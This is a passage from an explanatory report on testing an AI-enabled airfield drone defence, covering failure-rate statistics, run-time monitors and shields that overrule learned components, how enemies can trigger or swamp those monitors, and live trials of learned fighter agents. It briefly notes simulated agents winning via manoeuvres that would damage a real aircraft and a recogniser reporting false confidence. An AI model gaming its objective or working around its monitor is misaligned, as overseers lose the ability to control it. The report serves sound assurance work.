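In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over part of the old evidence. In their example, if the assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. In an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death in one city needed 19 million more in a second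 city if the assessor was 99% confident that it was no less safe there. At 80% confidence it needed 170 million, far more than in the first city, because the assessor had no separate reason to think that the car was safe in the second.

A weapons assessor will often struggle to defend even 80%. An enemy who keeps losing drones has good reason to change how he uses them, whereas a car's good record doesn't make the summer weather worse.

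### Trials that are not independent

If the airfield's team flies 300 trials over ten days, 30 a day, the trials on each day share the same weather, sensor calibration and crew. In the extreme case, where all the trials on a given day must have the same result, the team has in effect run only ten trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. The correct limit is probably somewhere in between. For the same reason, a raid by thirty drones is not thirty independent trials of the function.

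Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a growing number of failure-free trials can eventually lower the assessor's confidence if it was too weak to begin with. A very long run of passes could also occur because failures come in streaks and the trials happened to miss one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, offers a way to include such doubts in the calculation. Testers can reduce the problem more directly by spreading their trials over many days, crews and sites.

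### A system that changes after the test

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that trials support a claim only about the version tested. If engineers retrained the airfield's function every month to keep up with new drones, each version would need its own 2,995 trials, unless the engineers could justify believing that it was no worse than the previous one.

Littlewood and Strigini raise the same problem for repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault could be than the old one. Engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the program for a long time without failure.

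### Choosing an acceptable rate

Before choosing a limit, testers have to decide what they are counting, because a low error rate per aircraft can still mean many errors per year. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft pass the airfield every day, or 73,000 a year. If the function wrongly recommends engaging 0.1% of them, it does so 73 times a year. If the operator catches 95% of those errors, the airfield's defenses still fire on a friendly aircraft three or four times a year.

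The commander could instead start from the outcome he is willing to accept. If he accepts one such shot in ten years, with the same operator, the function may wrongly recommend engagement for at most 1 in 36,500 friendly aircraft. Showing this would take about 109,000 trials without a failure, which the fast simulator could run in under two minutes but which would be impossible in live flight. The calculation also depends on the operator's 95%, which the testers have to measure with real operators.

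Civil aviation uses a fixed threshold of this kind, at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this limit means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from the system's own faults. At the airfield, a stricter limit on firing at friendly aircraft may let more hostile drones through, so the commander needs a limit for each kind of failure.

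A comparison with human operators seems fairer, but it needs a reliable human failure rate. Kalra and Paddock note that even for driving, which totals nearly 3 trillion miles a year in the United States, many crashes go unreported and the death rate changes over time, falling from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Records of gunners' mistakes are probably much sparser. The airfield could test its gunners on the same simulated engagements as the function. If the gunners choose wrongly in exactly 1% of cases and the function in 0.5%, then by Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 1,240 trials are needed for an 80% chance of showing that the function is better. If the function's rate is 0.8%, about 12,400 are needed.

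Even if the function had the same average failure rate as the gunners, it would not be as safe, because different crews tend to make different mistakes, while an exploit that works on one copy of the function works on all of them.

Armed forces could also require the function to be no worse than the weapon it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to similar rules in rail transport and in American regulation of medical devices. This requirement is practical when the old weapon has a long record, but it can preserve a poor standard. And if the new weapon engages ten times as often as the old one, the same failure rate per engagement means ten times as many accidents.

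The best starting point is probably a fixed limit on unintended engagements, calculated from how often the defence will face friendly aircraft. The comparison with trained gunners is a useful extra condition, because a function could meet the limit and still make mistakes that the gunners would not.

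## Adding a run-time monitor that can overrule the learned component

When testers can neither prove that a learned component is safe nor run enough trials to show it, engineers can place a simpler run-time monitor between the component and the weapon. The monitor watches the component in use and replaces any command that would break a stated rule with a fallback, such as turning back or holding fire. Testers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback to show that the system keeps the rule, whatever the learned component does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the emerging standard way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems.

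The proof also holds after retraining because it does not depend on the learned component. If the airfield's developers retrain their function every month, they don't have to prove again that the monitor enforces its rules, but they do have to test whether each new version stops drones. Hobbs and colleagues intend the design to add confidence, but they still expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller.

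### One decision cycle

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor is a plain switch that determines at every moment whether the unverified controller or a simple backup controls the vehicle.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the monitor must brake while the car is still at least that far from the wall.

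Suppose a second learned function steers the airfield's interceptors, which fly at 100 metres per second and must stay inside a defended zone. The fallback is a hard turn with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about 2 g. The turn has a radius of 100²/20 = 500 metres, so an interceptor flying straight at the boundary gets 500 metres closer before it is flying parallel to it. The turn takes 0.3 seconds to begin, which adds 30 metres, and the measured position may be wrong by 20 metres, so the fallback needs 550 metres of room in total.

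Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the interceptor's position and velocity, and the learned function's command.
2. It predicts where the interceptor will be at the next check if it obeys the command.
3. It simulates the fallback turn from that predicted position.
4. It passes the command on if the simulated turn stays inside the zone. Otherwise it starts the turn now.

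At 560 metres from the boundary, the function commands "straight on". The interceptor will be at 550 metres by the next check, which leaves just enough room to turn, so the monitor lets the command through. At 550 metres, the same command would leave only 540, so the monitor starts the turn. The turn still works because the monitor checked that it would before passing the previous command. The same holds for every cycle, so an interceptor that starts with a working fallback never leaves the zone, whatever the learned function does.

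This assumes that the monitor predicts the turn correctly. A tailwind of 20 metres per second would raise the distance needed to about 720 metres, and a monitor that ignored the wind would act about 170 metres too late. Engineers can allow for the wind by simulating every path it might cause and using the worst one.

The fallback must also end in a state the vehicle can safely stay in. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle for as long as its fuel lasts. An interceptor with two minutes of battery left needs a cleared area where it can come down. Engineers also have to decide when the learned function gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the interceptor is clear of the boundary, it may steer straight back, and control may switch rapidly between the learned function and the fallback. The monitor can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a further condition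 is met.

### Gradual corrections and shields

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction than a switch. While a barrier certificate proves that a finished system stays safe, a control barrier function limits the commands that any controller can give in use. Let d be the distance to the boundary and u the speed towards it. The filter requires

u ≤ k × d

and changes the command as little as possible to meet that limit. With k = 0.1 per second, a small drone may approach at 50 metres per second from 500 metres away, but at only 5 from 50 metres away. It never crosses the boundary, because its permitted speed falls to zero as it gets there. This simple rule suits a vehicle that can change its velocity almost at once. For a fast interceptor, the barrier function would have to include the turning distance.

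Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders submit code to drive a group of small robots. Checking every program beforehand would take too long, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and uses a filter of this kind to stop the robots from colliding.

Shielding applies the same idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, often with rules about sequences of actions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that an agent must never choose the same action three times in a row. A program can build the shield from such a rule, and the shield substitutes a permitted action whenever the agent would break it. At the airfield, a shield could block "engage" until the object has failed to answer two consecutive identification queries.

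Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, also used shields during training, and in most of their experiments the agents learned better with them. The main drawback they report is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Shielding may cause another problem in a weapon. If the shield corrects every bad action and the reward doesn't penalise the correction, the agent has little reason to stop proposing bad actions, and may behave worse than one trained without a shield if the shield fails.

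### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014, although it overrules a human pilot rather than a learned component. US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to come within a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

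In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system worried as much about it acting too early as too late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The requirements therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third.

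Testers can trigger a fallback on purpose instead of waiting for a real emergency. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, had counted ten aircraft saved as of July 2020, or about 1.7 a year, compared with 2.6 crashes a year in the earlier period. These rates are close enough to suggest that the system prevents a large share of these crashes, but the number of aircraft and the hours flown may have changed, and not every F-16 had the system. A list of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

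Terrain stays where the map shows it, so monitoring for collisions with it is unusually easy. In 2017, AFRL also flight-tested a version that prevents collisions between aircraft, but later reported that this version could not enter service without a suitable encrypted data link to share the aircraft's positions. A weapon's monitor has the same difficulty because it must also track moving objects, including adversaries trying to deceive it.

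### Rules for the airfield's monitor

The airfield's engineers could start with three rules.

| Rule | What the monitor reads | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors stay inside the defended zone | Interceptor's position and velocity | Turn back and come down in a cleared area |
| Automatic mode lasts at most 20 minutes | A clock | Return to operator approval |
| No launch if a friendly aircraft could be near the interception | Positions that friendly aircraft broadcast | Refer to the operator, or hold fire in automatic mode |

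The third rule needs a distance. If a drone 2 km away approaches at 50 metres per second and the interceptor flies towards it at 100, they meet after about 13 seconds. A friendly helicopter flying at 60 metres per second can cover 800 metres in that time. With another 200 metres added for debris, the monitor must block the launch if a friendly aircraft is within 1 km of the predicted meeting point. If the interceptor can break off its attack in flight, the monitor can keep checking after launch and use a smaller distance.

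None of these checks establishes whether the classifier has labelled the object correctly. If it labels a friendly drone with a dead transponder as hostile, the monitor will still allow the launch as long as the interceptor is inside its zone, the 20 minutes have not run out and no other friendly aircraft is nearby. To catch the error, the monitor would have to identify the object independently, which no simple rule can do.

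Developers could use a second recogniser as a monitor. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense calls run-time assurance a deterministic "wrapper" but says that its anomaly detection may involve machine learning. A second recogniser might catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it would be just as hard to verify. A simple monitor can only limit where and when a misidentification leads to an attack.

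### When the function and the monitor fail together

Suppose the function makes a recommendation that breaks one of these rules in 0.1% of cases, and the monitor misses 1% of such failures. If the two fail independently, a bad recommendation gets through in 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of cases, or 1 in 100,000. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(function fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the function has failed)

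The last term may be far above 1% if both components rely on the same sensor. Suppose both receive a faulty data feed that places a friendly helicopter 3 km from its true position. The function recommends engaging a drone beside the helicopter, and the monitor allows it because the data show no friendly aircraft near the drone. If every failure happens this way, the monitor catches none of them and the combined failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

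| Share of the function's failures caused by a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,200 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a 10% share makes the combined rate about eleven times as high as the independent calculation suggests.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of the learned component's failures, testers have to see it catch 299 in a row. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that many failures would take about 299,000 engagements to occur, so testers will have to create them artificially. They should create some by feeding false data to both components at once, to check whether the monitor fails independently of the learned component.

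Giving the monitor its own receiver would reduce the overlap. The monitor can also check its inputs, as Auto GCAS does, so that a failed navigation unit can't make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. But a helicopter's reported position can be wrong by 3 km and still look reasonable, and an enemy who feeds in false positions will choose believable ones.

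### Verifying the monitor's own code

Monitors have faults too, as the safeguards on the XQ-58A did. Still, a monitor is ordinary software that engineers can inspect and prove correct, and AI is greatly reducing the work these proofs take.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the project's proofs show the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, when started from any of 239 specified entry points. The proofs cover only inputs under 64 MB and a model of one type of processor and operating system. The airfield's monitor would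 probably be far smaller than many of these libraries.

A monitor that never crashes can still enforce the wrong rule. If it reads a distance in kilometres as metres, it will turn the interceptors back in the wrong place without crashing. Engineers therefore need a proof that the code does what the rule requires. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof that the code of the messaging program Signal has the security properties its users rely on. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people still have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. For the airfield, those choices are the turning distance, the assumed wind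 and the 1 km distance around friendly aircraft.

### Fallbacks in combat

Turning back or holding fire may be wrong in a battle. In automatic mode, a monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of launches has a 26% chance of blocking at least one during an attack by thirty drones. Two rules may also conflict, for example if the turn that keeps an interceptor inside its zone takes it towards a friendly helicopter. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, which may mean breaking the other rule.

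Auto GCAS is designed not to act when its manoeuvre would be dangerous, such as during landing or refuelling in the air. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying. The airfield's commander could have similar controls, but any proof about the monitor would then hold only while the monitor is on and using buffers that the proof covers.

An enemy may also trigger the fallback deliberately. The monitor's rules are simple, so he can guess them without training an adversary. If thirty drones start 8 km away and approach at 50 metres per second alongside a friendly helicopter, the monitor refers each one to the operator. At six referrals a minute, the operator can judge 16 in the 160 seconds before they arrive, and the other 14 get through. In automatic mode, the monitor would hold fire on all thirty. The enemy could also jam the signals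 that carry friendly positions. The engineers must decide beforehand whether the monitor then holds fire, which leaves the airfield undefended, or allows launches, which leaves friendly aircraft unprotected.

These objections are much stronger against some rules than others. A geographic limit is almost always worth having, because an enemy who tricks the monitor into turning back one interceptor gains little. The rule about friendly aircraft can leave the airfield undefended, so the commander should decide how much protection to give up during an attack. To inform that decision, the testers can train an adversary against the function and the monitor together, rewarding it for every drone that gets through because of a fallback. They can then rerun the same attacks with the monitor off and count the hostile drones stopped and the friendly aircraft hit.

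## Moving from simulation to live trials

Almost every number the airfield's testers have used so far, from the interceptor's turning distance to the radar's error in rain, has come from a model. Live trials show whether those numbers are right, but they are expensive, so testers use them mainly to check the assumptions behind the cheaper tests.

### The sequence of tests

The Department of Defense's guidebook sets out stages that each replace one more part of the simulation with real equipment, people or opponents. The daily totals below for the airfield are invented.

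| Stage | What becomes real | What stays artificial | Engagements a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The function's software | Everything else | 86 million |
| Target hardware in the loop | The computer that will be fielded | Sensors, drones, operator | 540 |
| Operators at consoles | The operator | Sensors, drones | 180 |
| Live defence, simulated drones | Radar, weather, friendly aircraft | Hostile drones | 50 |
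| Closed range | Drones and interceptors | The drones' flight plans | 30 |
| Exercise with an opposing force | An opponent who makes choices | Safety rules, timetable | 5 |

The number of test cases falls by far the most at the second stage, because the fielded computer has to run in real time. A drone that flies in from 8 km at 50 metres per second takes 160 seconds to arrive. The simulator computes that engagement in a thousandth of a second, so it completes 160,000 engagements in the time one test rig takes to complete one. All the later stages together reduce the number of cases by only about another factor of 100. Testers can recover some of the loss by running many rigs at once.

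The rig shows whether recommendations arrive in time. Suppose the fielded computer needs 20 milliseconds for each object. That delay doesn't matter with one drone, but the function takes 0.6 seconds to process thirty, and each drone moves 30 metres in that time. A simulator that stops its clock until the function returns a result would hide this delay.

When real operators join the rig, testers can measure how many of the function's errors the operators catch and whether their trust in it roughly matches its reliability.

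The next stage mixes live and simulated equipment. The airfield's team could feed thirty simulated drones into the defence's software while a real helicopter flies past. Doing this with real drones and interceptors would be far too dangerous. But the simulated drones reach the software as data, without reflecting a radar pulse, so this test won't reveal whether the real radar tends to lose small plastic drones near the ground.

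On a closed range, the radar has to find real drones, but the test team plans every flight, so the trials cover only what the team thought of. In an exercise, the opposing force chooses how to attack, but the airfield might fit in only five such raids a day.

The Department of Defense advises testers to start with small parts of the system, such as a camera and its target detector, and then add the rest of the perception software before testing the whole system. It warns that even tests of the full system may miss behaviour that appears only in complex surroundings.

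### Checking the simulator

Validating a simulator means checking that its results match reality closely enough for a stated use. Testers write down the simulator's predictions for a set of flights, carry out the flights, and compare the results with the predictions. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

A tester who compares only average response times could approve a simulator that greatly underestimates how often the function responds too late. Suppose the simulator predicts that the function takes an average of 3 seconds to respond to a hostile drone within 2 km, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The live flights also average 3 seconds, but with a standard deviation of 1 second. If the times follow a bell curve, the function would exceed its 5-second limit in about 3 of 100,000 cases based on the simulator, but in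 about 2,300 of 100,000 based on the live flights.

If 20 flights give a measured standard deviation of 1 second, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.46 seconds, which is enough to show that the simulator's 0.5 seconds is too low. But the flights validate the simulator only for similar conditions, so flights on clear days can't show whether it is accurate in heavy rain.

The Department of Defense recommends that the government own the simulator, to keep it independent of the developer's goals, and that the simulator run the exact software that will be fielded. The shortage of data is harder to fix. How much of an agent's training carries over to the real aircraft depends on how closely the simulator matches it, but *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes data from real combat aircraft as scarce, costly and often classified.

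### When live and simulated results disagree

When results from large simulation batches conflict with a more accurate test, the Department of Defense tells testers to suspect the simulations first, because the conflict usually means that a model or an assumption behind them was wrong. The testers should then fix the model and rerun the earlier tests.

To find the faulty part, the airfield's testers can replay a flight's recorded sensor data through the function on the ground. Suppose the function recommended engaging a drone at 3.4 km in heavy rain, although the rule forbids engagement beyond 3 km. If the function gives the same recommendation in the replay, and the recording shows that the radar reported 2.9 km, the simulator's model of the radar is wrong. If the radar correctly reported 3.4 km and the function still recommends engagement, the fault is in the function, and the simulations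 missed it. If the recommendation differs in the replay, the testers should look at timing, hardware or mismatched software versions.

After correcting the radar model, the testers should compare it with flights they did not use for the correction, to check for overfitting. They also need to reconsider any flights they skipped because the old simulator predicted an easy pass.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

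Live tests can begin on a cheaper or safer aircraft than the final one. The Department of Defense suggests moving from simulated physics to small drones, then to a fighter such as the X-62A VISTA, and finally to the aircraft that will carry the software. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply data for early tests. But results from a stand-in may not hold for the final aircraft.

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has used it for more than two decades. DARPA and the school let learned agents fly it in the Air Combat Evolution programme, which followed the AlphaDogfight contest.

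The agents learned to dogfight over "billions" of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Some of those wins may have relied on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real F-16. The engineers added these rules before the live flights.

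One of the developers was Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, the winner of AlphaDogfight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a sequence much like the Pentagon's, from simulation to tests with the aircraft's hardware to supervised flight. Before an agent flew, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90% of the engagements in which it attacked and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those in which it defended. The company also scored how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed.

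The first safeguard in the air was a run-time monitor that, according to The Air Current, checks the aircraft against more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the monitor disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the engineers left it unchanged when they installed the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was therefore rated no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

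The safety pilots could also disengage the agent themselves. Under the training rules, conditions for stopping an engagement included descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft, according to Shield AI.

The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the flights took place in three periods up to September 2023, and engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, so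 the total may have been higher.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose to nose against the F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and TWZ reports no violations of the training rules.

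During the flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Shield AI says the agent's precision and safety improved immediately once engineers built this rule into training. Heron's agent had won AlphaDogfight with very aggressive gun attacks, so both agents' aggression may have had similar causes.

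The programme is good evidence that learned agents can fly a fighter close to another aircraft, inside a proven monitor, without a pilot intervening. It is much weaker evidence of how well they fight. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win–loss record for "national security" reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots, but outsiders can't check how often or from which starting positions.

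The clean safety record also comes from a series of different agents, since an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code changed per flight. It therefore sets no useful limit on how often the last version would fail. Even if a single version had flown 21 clean flights, its failure rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The flights therefore tested how the agents steered, but hardly tested whether they could find and recognise an enemy.

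### Combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to study missile evasion in a project called Have Remy. They wanted to know whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could fly a real aircraft. Aerospace America reports that they began with dozens of agents and moved the best through increasingly accurate simulators. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six live flights in which they tried to dodge simulated missiles.

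Most of the agents' manoeuvres were what the crews expected. Once, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Training may not have taught the agent to avoid this, because the simulator had no crew aboard who could get sick. The same turn could also be a problem in an uncrewed aircraft if its fuel system or payload can't tolerate negative g.

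Participants from the Air Force and Lockheed Martin agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to real flight. They did not judge the project by how many missiles the agents dodged, because some were impossible to evade. Without a published comparison of simulated and live results, it is hard to say how closely the two matched. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin as saying that its engineers tested updates to the agents within hours. It also includes a December 2025 announcement of a contract to give the X-62A a radar, which should help fill the gap in sensors.

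The Air Force has since moved beyond its single test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot on board who could switch it off. The next programme will test several agents together in combat beyond visual range.

The Air Force is also testing uncrewed fighters meant to accompany crewed ones. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that General Atomics' YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters by September 2026, although real trials of teamwork were still to come. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026), published that month, describes plans to include such drones in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

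The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, nearly six months after Anduril's YFQ-44A did so. News stories can overstate what such shots show. The YFQ-42A fired a real missile at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). According to an Air Force statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link to the weapon, and whether it carried out the operator's commands precisely. These checks are necessary, but none tests whether a learned function can pick the right target. The Air Force had ordered both types into production by the time of the shot.

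### Failures outside the laboratory

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that had done well on images from one sensor, which viewed a missile at an angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25% of the time but still reported about 90% confidence.

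This was a failure of the learned component, and a small test on the new data would have exposed it. A recogniser that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting five or fewer of ten images right. At 25% accuracy, that chance is 98%. Live data can therefore reveal errors this large quickly. The false confidence makes the error more dangerous, because an operator would have had no warning and a rule that refers doubtful objects would not have been triggered.

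Most of the trial failures reported in 2025 had more ordinary causes. Reuters described a US Navy test in July in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including broken communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

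Learned systems can have the same weakness at the interface between two products. The agents that flew the XQ-58A in 2023 and the aircraft came from completely separate programmes, according to the 40th FLTS (2024), the squadron that tested them.

In another Navy exercise, in May 2025, more than a dozen boats using Anduril's Lattice software shut themselves down after failing to follow instructions. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless someone corrected the software configuration, according to a Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

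The Journal also reported that a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an Anduril uncrewed fighter that August, and that an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Anduril replied that such failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. DroneXL (2025) reports that the company blamed a rotor for the crash of a Ghost X drone at an Army exercise in Germany. An Army officer said the drone also needed better power management in extreme cold.

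None of these accounts lists a learned component as a cause, but that doesn't show that learned components are more reliable than engines or data links. A collision or a fire is obvious, while a recogniser that ignores one drone in twenty may leave no visible evidence, and investigators may record the result as an ordinary miss. The Oregon crash could have had a mechanical cause, a software cause or both. To find out which, testers need recordings of the learned component's inputs and outputs so that they can replay the incident.

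Ordinary faults also use up trials. If a third of the airfield's 300 live trials end early because of a flat battery or a lost data link, only 200 test the function's recommendations. The other 100 still count as failures of the defence as a whole.

### The limits of test ranges

*Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists what the test ranges lack. Safety, security, cost and logistics restrict live testing. Modern weapons and the threats they face also need far more airspace than the ranges have.

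Even large test organisations fly few missions compared with the number needed to establish a low failure rate. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing at Edwards flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies committee. Even if it used them all to test the airfield's function, it would fall short of the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. Published live trials of counter-drone weapons are much smaller. In October 2025, a laser on an American aircraft carrier hit all 17 of its target drones, the maker's executives told Roaten in *US Navy tests containerised directed energy weapon*. That result leaves an upper limit of about 16% on the failure rate.

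Secrecy limits both the tests and their use as evidence. Testers may not want to switch on a secret jammer where others can record its signal. When they run a realistic test, they may have to classify the results, as DARPA did with the dogfights, and then few outside experts can check them for mistakes.

Targets that behave like enemy weapons are also scarce. DOT&E reports that the Navy still needs accredited stand-ins for drone swarms to test its shipboard lasers, and that ranges need more kinds of jammers. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. Simulation can't fully make up for the scarcity because, according to DOT&E, rival countries develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them.

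Live exercises also contain simulations, because the aircraft do not shoot each other down. A computer uses their positions and a model of each weapon to calculate which would have survived. If the airfield's exercise counts a hit whenever an interceptor comes within 5 metres of a drone, but the real warhead works only within 3 metres, the defence will look better than it is.

Human opponents in live trials must also follow safety rules. The pilots who fought the X-62A had to keep their distance from it and stay above a minimum altitude. At the airfield, safety officers would probably forbid the opposing force to fly over the fuel store, jam civilian radio or steer drones through a flock of birds. Even if the function failed on every slow drone among birds, an exercise under those rules would not reveal it.

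Testers can try some of the forbidden attacks by adding simulated drones to a live exercise, but this does not test whether the radar can distinguish real drones from real birds. They should also list every rule they gave the opposing force. An enemy will not follow those rules, and the commander can use the list to see which enemy attacks the defence has never faced in a live trial.

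## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field

The airfield's testers now have proofs, simulations, trained adversaries, a monitor and some live flights. Someone else has to decide whether this is enough to field the defence. Engineers usually present such evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The case divides one overall claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. British defence rules have long required such a case for safety.

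### An assurance case for the airfield

The overall claim is that the defence is acceptable for protecting this airfield against small drones for one year, within its operating envelope. The results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The function never recommends engaging an object with a valid identification reply | Two verifiers proved it for the fielded version of the network | The receiver may report a reply wrongly |
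| It rarely recommends engaging friendly aircraft that send no valid reply | No failures in 1 million simulated cases and 300 live flights | The simulator's model of how radar sees these aircraft |
| Operators catch most wrong recommendations | They caught 57 of 60 planted errors | There were few errors, and the operators knew it was a test |
| Enemies can't reliably get past the function | Five trained adversaries failed, and so did soldiers with cheap drones | Decoys and tactics that nobody tried |
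| Interceptors stay inside the defended zone | A proof of the monitor, and 200 deliberately triggered turns | The wind and position errors that the proof assumes |
| Automatic mode can handle thirty drones at once | Simulations, and 25 successful raids in exercises | No operator approves each shot, and 25 raids are few |

The testers can combine the first three claims to estimate how often the defence will fire on friendly aircraft. Suppose 5% of the 73,000 friendly aircraft that pass each year send no valid reply. If the receiver works, the proof covers the other 95%, which leaves 3,650 aircraft at risk. The expected number of shots per year is

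3,650 × (share the function wrongly recommends engaging) × (share of those errors the operators miss)

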